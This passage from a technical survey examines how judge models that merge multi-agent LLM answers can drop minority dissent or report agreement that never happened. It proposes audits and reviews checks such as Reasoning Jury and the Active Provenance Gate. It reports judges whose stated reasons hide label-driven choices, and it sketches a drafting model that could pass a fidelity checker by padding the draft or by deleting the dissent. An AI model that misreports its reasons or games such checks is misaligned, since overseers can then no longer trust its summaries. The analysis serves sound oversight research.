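A judge can also follow the majority and publish a dissent report beside its answer, stating the losing position and its reasons. Two systems from April 2026 do this. *Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes Meta Council, in which agents with different professional roles usually run on the same model. *Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a fourth model to merge their replies.

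| | Meta Council | Council Mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt requires | Dissenting views, with each dissenter's name, weight and confidence | Disagreements with each side's reasons, and findings that only one reply contains |
| Who decides what to include | The synthesising judge, but the safety officer's dissent always appears | The synthesising judge |
| Evidence that dissent survives | None reported | None reported |

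In Meta Council, each agent gives a recommendation, a confidence score and a list of points on which a reasonable expert might disagree with it. The judge then writes a document with seven sections, one of them for dissent. One agent, the safety officer, has double weight, and the system highlights its dissent even if every other agent disagrees. This rule would ensure that Agent D's failed payment test was highlighted if D were the safety officer, but the judge would decide how to treat an objection from any other agent.

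Liu counted how many agents raised dissenting points, but not how many of those points reached the final document. Of 5 agents, 4.4 to 5.0 raised dissenting points with a Qwen model, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Every agent was prompted to raise such points, so the Qwen figures reflect compliance more than real disagreement. A separate measure of whether the dissent was correct stayed near zero, which Liu attributes to the difficulty of scoring free text.

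Liu claims that synthesis beat picking the most confident agent by 29% to 58% on open questions. The score measures overlap with a reference answer's wording, so a longer document could score higher by mentioning more terms, and no people evaluated the results. On multiple-choice questions about law, synthesis scored 50% and the most confident agent 75%. In software engineering, the scores were 50% and 80%. Each test had only 20 questions, but in both, the synthesised answers, which came with a dissent section, were less accurate than the most confident agent's. A query cost between $0.002 and $1.59 depending on the model, and synthesis added 90 to 100 seconds.

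The weights beside each dissent may also mislead readers. Meta Council assigns them by matching an agent's role to the subject, but giving all agents equal weight produced slightly better answers. A low weight is therefore poor evidence that a dissent is weak.

Council Mode divides its output into consensus, disagreement, unique findings and a final analysis. Its formulas place a claim under consensus only if all three replies support it, and under unique findings only if exactly one does. If two replies make a claim and the third neither makes nor contradicts it, the claim belongs in none of the first three sections. The judge can still mention it in the analysis, but the formulas don't require it.

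The formulas also describe a complete list of single-source claims, but the judge produces its list by following a prompt, so it may be incomplete. For example, the judge can merge D's failed test into a general remark about unreliable tests, which removes it from the unique findings without violating any instruction the judge recognises.

Wu and colleagues claim that Council Mode preserves valuable minority insights, but they measured false claims in the output. The rate was 10.7% for Council Mode, compared with 14.2% when a majority vote replaced the structured synthesis and 16.7% for the best single model. These figures suggest that the synthesis filters out errors, but they don't measure how many true minority claims it also removes. Wu and colleagues also assume in part of their theoretical argument for the design that the three models make independent errors, although they acknowledge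 that real errors are correlated.

### Does reporting dissent give it too much weight?

Most dissent is wrong. In *Minority Sentinel*, reporting every split would have added a dissent to 39% of the answers, and about three quarters of those dissents would have been wrong. Readers would spend time on them, and some would abandon a correct answer. Giving a weak objection its own section can also make it look as credible as the main answer. If nearly every answer has a dissent section, readers may start skipping it and miss a serious objection.

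Some evidence also supports reporting dissent. Liu cites experiments in which people relied too much on panels of AI advisers that agreed closely, while a single dissenting adviser helped them judge when to rely on the advice. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) argues that visible dissent does less harm than hidden conflict in high-stakes decisions, but does not measure this. Neither source shows that readers benefit from long lists of objections.

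The main reply to the objection is that overruling the majority and reporting a dissent are separate decisions. In the release example, let *p* be the probability that the failed test reveals a real fault. Suppose a delay costs €10,000, a faulty release costs €100,000, and an engineer can settle the question for €500.

- **The factual finding:** "the payment code is faulty" is more likely true than false only if *p* is above 50%.
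- **The recommendation:** holding the release has the lower expected cost if 100,000*p* > 10,000, so *p* must be above 10%.
- **The dissent report:** if the company would otherwise release, finding a real fault saves €90,000. The check is worth its cost if 90,000*p* > 500, so *p* must be above about 0.6%.

If there is a 5% chance that the code doesn't work, the judge should recommend release and report the failed test as something to check first. At 25%, it should recommend holding the release, even though the code probably works. A minority position can therefore determine what the group should do even when that position is probably wrong about the facts.

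The low threshold for reporting also protects against a judge that underestimates the minority. If *p* is really 25% and the judge puts it at 5%, the recommendation is wrong, but someone who can investigate the failed test still learns of it. The threshold also excludes objections that nobody could check or that would change nothing, so readers have less to review. To avoid giving a weak position too much weight, the report can state how many agents hold it, what evidence they gave and why the judge rejected it.

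These thresholds apply only when the question has a factually correct answer. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) studied 120 deliberations on two policy questions, in which agents represented different values. It treats convergence as a failure, and running the agents on different models reduced artificial agreement. If the four release agents disagree only about how much risk to accept for a quicker fix, the judge can report both sets of priorities and leave the choice to the company.

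## How can an audit track what became of each input?

A dissent report contains only what the judge put in it, so it can include an objection but omit the facts that made the objection serious. To find such gaps, an auditor must compare the merged answer with everything the judge received. The comparison takes six steps.

1. **Freeze the inputs.** Save the exact text the judge receives before it writes anything.
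2. **Split the inputs into claims.** Each claim should make sense on its own.
3. **Group equivalent claims.** List every agent that made each one.
4. **Assign each claim a fate.** The judge kept it, kept it with a qualification, rejected it with a reason, or silently omitted it.
5. **Check the reasons.** Every rejection needs one that addresses the claim.
6. **Compare the fates by side.** Calculate the rates separately for majority and minority claims.

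Wan and colleagues' DELIBTRACE and Krishnan's cards also follow facts or ideas forward, but they record only whether an item survived, not whether anyone gave a reason for dropping it. Checks that start from the merged answer and look for a source for each sentence can't find missing claims.

### Freezing and splitting

The saved record should include the judge's instructions, the order and labels of the replies, and the version of each model. It should also include the agents' first replies, because the agents can drop a fact during discussion before the judge sees it.

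An intact log can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's log that is signed and "hash-chained", meaning each entry contains a code computed from the previous one, so later edits are detectable. The log passes verification and contains three external emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. An auditor of a synthesising judge should likewise check the number of replies in the log against a second record, such as the model provider's usage data.

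When splitting replies into claims, the auditor has to keep conditions attached. "The release is safe if the payment test passes" must not become "the release is safe". The size of the claims also affects the results. In the release example, Agent D's report that a test failed twice and left a customer charged could count as one claim or three. If it counts as one, a merged answer that mentions only the failure may receive credit for the whole report. The auditor should split both sides' replies by the same rules and finish before reading the merged answer, so that what survived doesn't influence how the claims are divided.

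### Reservations that disappear into other claims

Grouping similar claims can hide the loss that the audit is meant to find. Suppose Agent B writes that the team can return to the old version within ten minutes. Agent D writes the same but adds that returning doesn't refund customers whom the new version has already charged. A program that groups claims by similarity may treat the two statements as equivalent because they share most of their content. If it does, and the merged answer repeats B's statement, the audit will record D's as kept even though the warning about refunds is missing.

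Measuring the similarity between whole texts is no safer. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites a warning by Huang and colleagues that systems can suppress minority views even when their summaries are semantically similar.

A stricter rule is to group two claims only if each follows from the other. D's statement implies B's but not the reverse, so they need separate entries, with a link showing that D's qualifies B's. The auditor can then look for claims that the judge kept without their qualifications.

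*AutoResearch* (2026) addresses a related problem with a ledger that links each claim in automated research to its evidence. Some claims depend on several pieces of evidence together. If one piece is missing, the ledger keeps a place for it in the set, because removing a missing premise would silently weaken the claim.

The opposite mistake is to leave equivalent claims ungrouped. A point that three agents made would then count three times, and if the judge kept it, the majority's survival rate would rise.

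### Assigning fates and demanding reasons

A claim counts as kept if someone who read only the merged answer would learn it. A reader of "Some test instability remains" wouldn't learn that a customer was charged, so D's claim about the charge counts as omitted. A claim counts as qualified if the merged answer adds a limit to it, such as "the failure occurred only on one older phone", but not if the merged answer only makes it vaguer.

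Some claims are still unresolved when the judge writes. *Gamma* (2026), a robotics system, has a verifier that can admit, defer, correct or reject each claim its agents make. In one case, an agent claimed that the robot had pressed a button. The verifier deferred the claim while the button was visible and admitted it once the button disappeared under the gripper. A deferred claim has no effect, but the verifier keeps rechecking it until it can decide or the episode ends. For the software release, a similar "pending" mark could show that the failed test still needs an engineer's explanation.

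A record can also mark a decision as settled while preserving the objections to it. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a symbolic record of conversations that includes the status "resolved with dissent". In its example, Alice has the authority to choose a design for a product launch. Bob accepts her decision but doesn't retract his objection. The record includes who dissented, why, what would change their mind, and which conditions should reopen the decision.

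Researchers and governments already have ways of accounting for what they reject. Reviewers who follow PRISMA, a widely used reporting guideline for systematic reviews, are expected to name the studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, and to explain why. They also use a flow diagram to account for every record found, so the totals have to add up. In the United States, federal agencies must respond to significant public comments on a proposed rule. Both practices require explanations for only some items, since a review may start with thousands of irrelevant records and an agency may receive thousands of comments. Someone therefore has to decide which items to explain. An audit of a few dozen claims can avoid that decision by explaining what happened to each one.

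In a protocol from *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), one of three agents must account for dissenting claims during the discussion. This agent, the "Minority Evidence Adjudicator", has to integrate every sound claim that differs from the emerging consensus and refute every incorrect one with evidence. The protocol has no outcome for a claim that nobody can yet settle. The adjudicator has also answered the question itself, so it may be judging objections to its own view.

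*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lets a group accept a proposal only if the objector has either withdrawn each concrete, checkable objection or acknowledged a written rebuttal to it. This lets D see how the others answered its point. But language models often give way to their peers, so D's acknowledgement would be weak evidence that the rebuttal was right. The protocol also ignores objections based only on preference, so it is unsuitable for disagreements about priorities.

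### An invented example with 20 claims

Suppose the four agents in the release example make 20 different claims after grouping. Agents A, B and C, who favour release, make 12 of them, and D makes the other 8. The judge recommends release with monitoring, and the auditor records these outcomes for the claims.

| | Majority (A, B and C) | Minority (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with or without a qualification | 9 | 2 |
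| Rejected with a reason | 2 | 1 |
| Silently omitted | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |
| Survival rate | 75% | 25% |
| Silent-omission rate | 8% | 63% |

The judge openly rejected similar shares of both sides' claims, 17% and 13%. Almost all the difference in how it treated the two sides came from claims it omitted without comment.

| D's claim | Fate |
|---|---|
| An automated payment test failed last night | Kept |
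| Nobody has explained the failure | Kept |
| The release should wait for an explanation | Rejected because customers need the fix |
| The test failed twice | Silently omitted |
| The test customer stayed charged | Silently omitted |
| The same test passed on the old version | Silently omitted |
| The blocking list doesn't cover cancelled payments | Silently omitted |
| Returning to the old version doesn't refund anyone | Silently omitted |

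The merged answer appears to acknowledge D's objection, because it mentions an unexplained test failure. But it leaves out that the fault could cost customers money, and that two of the majority's main arguments, the closed bugs and the quick return to the old version, don't address it.

The rates depend heavily on how the auditor groups claims. If the auditor had treated D's last two claims as equivalent to the statements they qualify, four of D's eight claims would have survived. That would have doubled its survival rate to 50% and lowered its silent-omission rate to 38%. Counting repetitions separately would have raised the majority's survival rate. If two agents had made each of its nine surviving claims and one agent had made each of the other three, the rate would have been 18 out of 21, or 86%.

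### Why the gap is a warning and not proof

Chance alone could produce a gap like this. If the judge had kept 11 of the 20 claims at random, two or fewer of D's would have survived about 4% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence because it treats the omissions as separate events, when a judge that cuts one paragraph can remove five claims at once. The auditor should therefore repeat the merge and examine many different questions.

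D's claims may also have been weaker. To test this, someone has to rate how important and well supported each claim is, then compare how often claims of equal quality survived. The next table shows two possible sets of ratings that both fit the totals above.

| Ratings | Quality of claim | Majority claims kept | Minority claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | Strong | 9 of 10 | 2 of 2 |
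| First possibility | Weak | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Second possibility | Strong | 7 of 8 | 2 of 5 |
| Second possibility | Weak | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Under the first set of ratings, the judge kept nearly all the strong claims and none of the weak ones, whichever side made them. The difference in survival between the two sides then comes from the quality of their claims, although the judge still gave no reason for most of its omissions. Under the second set, the judge kept 88% of the majority's strong claims but only 40% of the minority's. That would suggest a bias toward the majority, which a larger sample could confirm.

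The rater must not know who made a claim or what happened to it. A rater who knows that the judge omitted a claim may assume it was minor, and one who knows that three agents made it may assume it was sound. Style can also reveal who made a claim, so the auditor should first reword the claims in one plain style. The rater does need to see the question and the related claims, because a claim's importance can depend on them. For example, the fact that the old version issues no refunds matters only if the new one might charge someone wrongly.

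Mistakes in matching claims can create a false gap between the two sides' survival rates. Suppose the judge kept 75% of each side's claims, but the auditor's program missed 10% of the surviving majority claims and 40% of the surviving minority claims. The measured survival rates would be 67.5% for the majority and 45% for the minority. Unusual claims may well be harder to recognise after rewording, so people need to check a sample from each side, not only an overall sample.

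A pattern across many decisions is more informative than one answer. *Living constitutions* (2026) makes this point about groups of people who write rules for AI models. If one constituency is always in the minority, the process has a fault, but people can diagnose it only if the losing positions were recorded. A similar record for a panel of agents could show that the judge regularly drops the security reviewer's claims.

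### The consensus map in Reasoning Jury

Several published systems keep part of such a record. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of language models to find errors in long solutions to mathematics problems. Each "juror" first works alone and lists the errors it finds, with the step, a quotation and a severity rating for each. The system then combines the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, a judge reads the problem, the solution and all the lists, then writes one final list. In deliberation, a moderator directs a discussion among the jurors and keeps a "consensus map" of their claims.

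Each entry in the map lists the jurors who support the claim and the juror who worded it best. After every turn, the moderator checks whether the speaker endorsed, contested or didn't address each entry, and updates the list of supporters. A claim reaches consensus if most jurors endorse it, or if one juror raises it and nobody contests it. The second rule helps protect private facts, because a point that only one agent found can be kept even if the others never address it.

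The moderator must also keep the most specific wording. In the prompt's example, one juror writes that a solution uses the wrong formula for the energy needed to grind particles, and the juror gives both the wrong formula and the correct one. Another writes only that the energy formula is "applied incorrectly". The moderator must use the first version. This keeps a precise claim from becoming vague, but it counts the second juror as supporting details it never mentioned, so the number of supporters can overstate how far the jurors agree.

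The map also omits some of what the moderator checks. It has a field for a claim's supporters but none for jurors who contested it or stayed silent, so an auditor has to look for them in the transcript. The final verdict does list dissenting views, and the system saves the original lists. The consolidation prompt is less helpful because it limits the output to the final findings and forbids commentary on the panel. A rejected finding therefore disappears without explanation, and an auditor can discover it only by comparing the final list with the originals.

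Wang, Singh and colleagues tested the system on 200 solutions in which people had marked about 780 defective steps. The jury was five small and medium-sized open-weight models. In the table, recall is the share of defective steps that a method flagged, and precision is the share of flagged steps that were defective.

| Way of combining the lists | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every juror's flags | 78.5% | 74.2% |
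| Majority vote | 38.2% | 92.5% |
| Consolidation | 71.3% | 82.9% |
| Deliberation | 77.4% | 78.3% |

Majority voting lost about half of the real defects that at least one juror had found. Consolidation did much better. Calculated from the published rates, it ended with about 56 fewer correct flags and about 98 fewer wrong ones than the combined lists. These are net figures, because the judge could also add its own flags. Most of the flags it removed were wrong, so a low survival rate alone doesn't show that a judge is biased.

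The test scores only which steps the jury flagged, not the descriptions, evidence or dissenting views, so it doesn't show whether the map recorded each juror's position correctly.

### The Monarch Initiative's record

The record closest to the full procedure comes from biomedicine. Monarch Initiative's *Cross-Provider Research Synthesis* sets out how curators compare AI-written research reports on the same disorder from different providers. A curator reads every report in full and writes a "harmonized finding", a neutral statement of one claim. For each report, the curator then records:

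- its stance on the claim (concordant, partial, contradictory or silent)
- a similarity score from 0 to 1
- an exact quotation from the report
- an explanation of the stance
- the sources that the report cites

The curator also marks the claim as integrated, rejected or a "lead". A program derives the level of consensus from the stances. A claim is a conflict if any report contradicts it, and "single" if only one report asserts it. In the release example, D's claim that the customer stayed charged would be "single", because the other three agents didn't mention it. A simple vote count might wrongly treat their silence as three votes against.

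A program checks that each quotation appears in the report. This catches invented quotations, but it can't detect a wrong stance or a claim for which the curator made no entry. The format has an optional field for describing what the curator didn't integrate, so a rejection may still lack a reason.

Two other features of the record would suit an audit of a synthesising judge. It includes failed runs, so that a missing report doesn't look like one that nobody requested. It also attaches a warning about a false citation to the report that contained it rather than to the claim. Curators often drop a claim that rests on a false citation, and if the warning disappeared with the claim, the next reader might trust the report again.

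A curator writes the whole record by hand. Monarch Initiative rejected tools that fill in part of it, because they would nudge the curator towards the tool's framing. The reference example compares two reports on a type of lung cancer and has eight findings, so the method is practical for important questions but too slow for a system that merges thousands of answers a day.

### Measuring influence instead of claims

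Researchers led from Virginia Tech track how agents' positions change during a debate. In the framework that Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose, each agent states its position in every round on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). An agent *a* gains influence whenever another agent moves closer to the position *a* held in the previous round. A model scores the reasoning behind each move from 0 to 1, and this score is the amount of influence gained. If *p*ₐ is agent *a*'s share of all the influence and there are *A* agents, then

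influence asymmetry = 1 − *H*(*p*) / log *A*, where *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₐ log *p*ₐ.

The result is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. With three agents and shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is about 0.42.

A second measure, balance, detects sudden agreement. Let *C*_total be the total fall in the spread of positions, *C*_max the largest fall in a single round, *V* the number of times the spread switches between narrowing and widening, and *T* the number of rounds. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

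balance = (1 − *C*_max / *C*_total) × (1 − *V* / (*T* − 2)).

If the spread falls steadily from 1.5 to 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, balance is about 0.67. If it drops from 1.5 to 0.6 in one round and stays there, balance is 0.

The researchers tested both measures by sabotaging debates. Telling one agent to dominate cut the score for evenly shared influence by 83%, and forcing early agreement cut balance by 76%. They also showed people 60 pairs of debates about city planning and 60 about politics, and asked which debate in each pair showed better deliberation. Depending on the model and subject, people preferred the debate with more evenly shared influence in 65% to 76% of cases, and agreed with a model judge's choice in 56% to 63%. But the instructions told people to consider fairness of influence, which explains some of their agreement with the influence score.

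Influence asymmetry also misses a dominant majority, though it can detect a single dominant agent. If six of seven agents agree from the start and the seventh gives in, all six gain equal influence, so the asymmetry is only about 0.08. Neither measure covers what a judge does afterwards, so they can show that D abandoned its objection during the discussion but not that the judge left it out.

An auditor can also ask the agents whether the merged answer represents them. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), agents stand in for lawmakers and write position statements that stay fixed. A mediator drafts group statements, and each agent rates how well a draft represents its own position. Because the positions are fixed, an agent can't gradually adapt its view to fit the draft. The system then averages the ratings, which can hide a neglected minority. On a five-point scale,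 three ratings of 5 and one of 1 have the same average as four ratings of 4, so an auditor should report the ratings separately for each side of the disagreement.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes several measures for groups of people that could also apply to agents. An "erasure" score rises when no part of the merged statement resembles an important criticism. Participants can ask what their contribution influenced and can challenge a clause that misrepresents them. Knockout regeneration checks influence directly by removing a contribution and regenerating the clause. The erasure score relies on similarity, so it may miss a reservation that the merged statement left out. The knockout test can also mislead if several agents made the same claim. Removing one copy may change nothing even if the claim was decisive, so the auditor would have to remove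 every copy. Zaghouani reports no test of the proposal.

None of these systems has a published test of whether it labels what became of each input as human coders would. The closest checks compare narrower units, such as the flagged steps in Wang, Singh and colleagues' work, or broader ones, such as the whole debates in Pitre and colleagues' work.

A direct test would have two people code the same claims independently and compare their fates with each other and with the program's. The comparison should allow for agreement by chance, as Cohen's kappa does. If *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e the agreement expected by chance,

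κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e).

If two coders each mark 30 of 100 claims as silently omitted and agree on 85 of the 100, the agreement expected by chance is 58%, and κ is about 0.64.

### Who should keep the record?

The judge can record what became of each input with the least extra work, since it has already read them all, but its explanations may be rationalisations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by having them choose the better of two texts and explain why. One text was labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then the labels were swapped. The swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 on creative writing, yet neither model mentioned the dates in its explanations. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 mentioned them in about half of their explanations on factual questions,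 but the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. These are older models, and they were choosing between texts, not accounting for omissions. Still, a judge that omitted an agent's claim because that agent was outnumbered could similarly write that the claim was "outside the scope".

Making the judge commit to its assessment before it decides may help. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tests a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each text, including quotations, and can't edit the notes later. It scores and ranks the texts using only those notes. This made its decisions and explanations markedly less sensitive to misleading labels. A synthesising judge could record its assessment of every claim in the same way before it writes the merged answer. The notes might still be biased, but the judge couldn't adjust them to fit the answer.

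A separate auditor can assign each input's fate, because the task requires only the frozen inputs and the merged answer. The auditor should come from a different model family and shouldn't know which side is the majority. Wang, Singh and colleagues use a related safeguard, hiding the problem and the solution from their moderator. They argue that a moderator with its own opinion could suppress dissent by never letting dissenters speak. They didn't test this safeguard separately, and the choice of moderator still changed the jury's overall score by 2.6 to 3.7 points. In consolidation, where the judge sees everything, the choice of judge changed the score by more than 6 points.

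The judge still has to supply its reasons, but the auditor can test them. Suppose the judge's stated reason for rejecting D's claim is that the failed test ran on an old version. The auditor checks whether the inputs support that statement, then repeats the merge several times with that detail removed. If the judge rejects the claim just as often, the stated reason probably didn't cause the rejection.

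## Can checking the draft against its sources prevent invented agreement?

An auditor who works from saved records usually finds a problem after users have read the merged answer. A system can instead check each draft before publishing it and hold back any that fail. These checks are mainly meant to catch fabricated consensus, where the merged answer reports an agreement the agents did not reach.

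In the release example, a judge might write, "The reviewers agree that the release can go ahead with monitoring," even though D did not agree to that. A subtler version is "All four reviewers put customers first." That may be true, but if it introduces a recommendation to release, readers will think the reviewers shared a plan when they actually disagreed about a payment fault. Agents can also persuade one another of a wrong answer, but then the agreement is real and a faithful judge should report it.

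Asking a model for common ground seems to encourage this kind of error. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of 2 to 10 news articles or conversations and asked for the main points on one subtopic. When asked only for points that several documents shared, the models wrote shorter summaries, but the share of wrong points rose on average, by 10.47% for news and 4.20% for conversations. Some of the rise may come from a stricter standard, because a true point from a single document now counted as wrong. But presenting one source's point as common to several is the same mistake a judge makes when it invents agreement.

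### How the Active Provenance Gate works

In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak built a check called the Active Provenance Gate, which runs after the debate and before the answer is published. They tested it on simulated meetings of a crisis committee with a fixed budget, where shocks such as conflicting sensor data pushed the agents into deadlock.

1. A program freezes the record. It contains the public transcript, the documents the agents retrieved and their private notes on strategy.
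2. A drafting model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes a merged answer. It may shorten the material, point out conflicts and draw logical conclusions, but it may not use outside facts.
3. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks whether the record supports each sentence. It returns a verdict, a score and a list of unsupported sentences.
4. If the score is below 0.95, the program rejects the draft, even if the checker's verdict was favourable.
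5. The drafting model receives the list and has to remove or neutralise those sentences. It gets three attempts in total.
6. If the last draft still scores below 0.95, the system publishes a divergence report, which lists the unresolved claims and the parts of the record that conflict.

The score is called provenance fidelity. If *C* is the set of sentences in the draft, and *A*(*c*) is 1 when the record supports sentence *c* and 0 when it doesn't, then

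provenance fidelity = Σ *A*(*c*) / |*C*|, summed over all *c* in *C*.

A report of fewer than 20 sentences passes only if the record supports every sentence. For example, a 10-sentence report with one unsupported sentence scores 0.9 and fails. A 20-sentence report can pass with one unsupported sentence, and a 40-sentence report can pass with two.

Every sentence counts equally, so the unsupported one could be the sentence that claims agreement. A drafting model could even make the failed 10-sentence report pass by adding ten supported sentences, however trivial, because 19 out of 20 is exactly 0.95.

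Masłowski and Chudziak also tried thresholds of 0.77 and 0.99, with ten runs each, and judged 0.95 the best compromise. The choice between 0.95 and 0.99 can only make a difference for reports of at least 20 sentences.

### Did the gate work?

The main experiment covered 90 simulated debates.

| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average fidelity of the first draft | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Average fidelity of the last draft | 0.617 | 0.586 |
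| Debates that ended in a divergence report | 75% | 60% |

Revision at least doubled the average score, but most drafts still failed. If the averages and percentages cover the same debates, the rejected drafts averaged about 0.5 under high conflict and about 0.33 under low conflict. The overall averages therefore combine some drafts that passed with many that remained far below the threshold.

Masłowski and Chudziak's figures don't support their conclusion that an ordinary summariser works as intended under mild conflict and becomes unreliable when the stakes are highest. The first and last drafts both scored lower under low conflict. Only the share of divergence reports changed in the expected direction, and with 90 debates in total, that 15-point gap could easily be due to chance.

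They also showed 33 people the raw record of two debates, each with an ordinary merged answer and the gate's output. Two thirds found the ordinary answers more "fluent and diplomatic". For the debate that had ended in deadlock, the gate produced a divergence report, which 25 people (75.8%) found more faithful to the evidence than the ordinary answer's invented compromise. Participants also trusted the report more, rating it 3.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.45 for the compromise, a statistically significant difference. In the other debate, about dividing up energy supplies, trust was similar for both versions.

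The abstract describes the 75.8% as people who "preferred" the divergence report, but the reported result is about faithfulness. Participants could also compare each answer with the debate, which ordinary users rarely do. The result comes from one deadlocked debate and a convenience sample of mostly students and graduates, so it gives only modest support for publishing divergence reports.

### How much of the failure came from the prompt?

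Masłowski and Chudziak deliberately prompted the drafting model to seek consensus and gave it no explicit way to report that there was none. They did this to imitate organisations that punish indecision, but it means that the first drafts' low scores are partly due to the prompt. When the committee was truly deadlocked, the model had to look for a compromise that the record couldn't support. With the option to write "The committee reached no agreement", it could have given a supported answer on the first attempt. Yao and colleagues' synthesiser prompt, which lets the judge state a contradiction objectively, would have been a fairer baseline.

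Permission to report disagreement might not have solved the problem on its own. Belem and colleagues also asked models to summarise subtopics that the documents didn't discuss, and told them to answer "No insights found" when a subtopic was missing. GPT-4o still wrote a summary up to 44% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 79%. Llama 3.1 70B correctly declined for 71% of the news sets. These models date from 2024, and recognising that a topic is missing is a different task from recognising that people disagree about it. But the test suggests that a drafting model needs both an option to report disagreement and a check on whether it uses that option.

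The prompt may also explain why so many low-conflict drafts failed. A committee's report usually has to recommend something, and a new recommendation may go beyond what the record strictly implies. Suppose all four release agents wanted the failed test explained, and the judge wrote, "An engineer should examine the payment log on Thursday." The advice might be sensible, but no agent gave it, so a strict checker would reject it. The figures don't separate drafts that failed for this reason from drafts that invented an agreement.

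The system publishes a divergence report whenever its drafts lack support, whether or not the agents disagree. If the agents agreed but the drafting model wrote badly, the report would wrongly indicate a disagreement. Separate messages for "the agents disagree" and "the system couldn't produce a supported answer" would serve readers better.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a system that bases its report on the agents' votes instead. After each round, a statistical test decides whether the debate can stop. If the agents remain divided, the system sends a person a no-consensus report with the individual high-confidence votes, so it doesn't have to infer disagreement from a bad draft. However, the report might leave out a correct objection from a hesitant agent. The results so far come from a simulation without real language models.

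### The checker marks its own work

The stronger Gemini model decides which sentences the drafting model must change, and its scores are also the evidence that the changes worked. The rise in score from 0.288 to 0.617 could mean that the drafts became more faithful, or that the drafting model learned from the hints which wording the checker accepts. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge this circularity and call for comparison with human annotations. Without that comparison, nobody knows how many of the rejected sentences lacked support.

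The choice of checker made a large difference. When Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and checked the drafts, it wrongly approved 85.6% of unsafe compromises. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts an average fidelity of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of the outputs that combined irreconcilable positions. Masłowski and Chudziak infer that the checker should be a different and more capable model, but the experiment changed both properties at once, so it doesn't show which one helped. Having Gemini 3.1 Pro check its own drafts, or having a model of Flash's ability from another company check Flash's drafts, could separate the two explanations.

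Other research suggests that copies of one model are poor checks on each other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between identical judges' errors on one benchmark at 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, three judges are worth only about 1.03 independent votes. Those judges assessed other models' answers, though, so the figures don't directly measure how well a model checks its own draft.

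A different model may still approve too much. *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* (2025), which is not the similarly titled paper by Song and colleagues, tested models that validate feedback on 366 incorrect programs by school students. The validators recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of three models flagged 1.7% of the sentence pairs in a grammar benchmark, although 5.5% were faulty by the study's count. A checker with the same bias would let invented agreement through and still report a high fidelity score.

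### A perfect score without the minority

Even a flawless checker would accept this merged answer for the release example: "Agents A, B and C recommend release. The developers have closed every bug on the blocking list. The team can return to the old version within ten minutes." The record supports all three sentences, so the provenance fidelity is 1.0, even though the answer omits Agent D and the failed payment test.

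The gate checks only the sentences in the draft, so catching this loss requires the input-to-output audit described earlier. Readers may also infer that the agents agreed because the merged answer mentions no objection. A sentence-by-sentence check cannot catch this, since no sentence in the answer states that they agreed.

Revision can make such omissions worse. Suppose a 10-sentence draft has seven supported sentences and three unsupported ones. One of the three, "D believes the payment system is unsafe," garbles D's objection. D reported only a failed test, so the checker is right to reject the sentence. The drafting model can then correct it or delete it. Deleting all three unsupported sentences raises the score from 0.7 to 1.0 but removes the draft's only mention of dissent. Correcting the sentence about D is harder and wouldn't earn a higher score.

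Masłowski and Chudziak report that drafts which passed after revision kept 97.3% of their original length, so the drafting model didn't just delete sentences. But the first and final drafts overlapped little in meaning, which the researchers interpret as a move from rhetoric to concrete, verified directives. The low overlap could also mean that the new text covered different parts of the debate. The experiment didn't measure how much of each side's case survived.

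Belem and colleagues found a similar trade-off with simpler filters. They tried five ways of cleaning up model-written summaries. The filters cut invented content by up to 7 percentage points but also removed up to 6 points of relevant content.

### Asking the agents to ratify the draft

The agents can serve as a second check, since D is well placed to notice that its objection is missing. In ratification, the judge shows them its draft and publishes it only if enough of them approve.

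Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested one version, called a Committee, in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*. (This is not the Du whose debates appear earlier.) A coordinator collects the other models' answers and drafts a motion. Each model then votes to prefer it, reject it or abstain. The motion passes once support reaches 50%. Otherwise the process repeats, for up to five rounds. If no motion passes, the system returns the majority's answer.

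The test questions come from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and leave out the information needed to answer them. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score simplifies to

(stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / all answers.

A score of 0 can therefore mean that a model always declined to guess, or that it guessed equally often in both directions.

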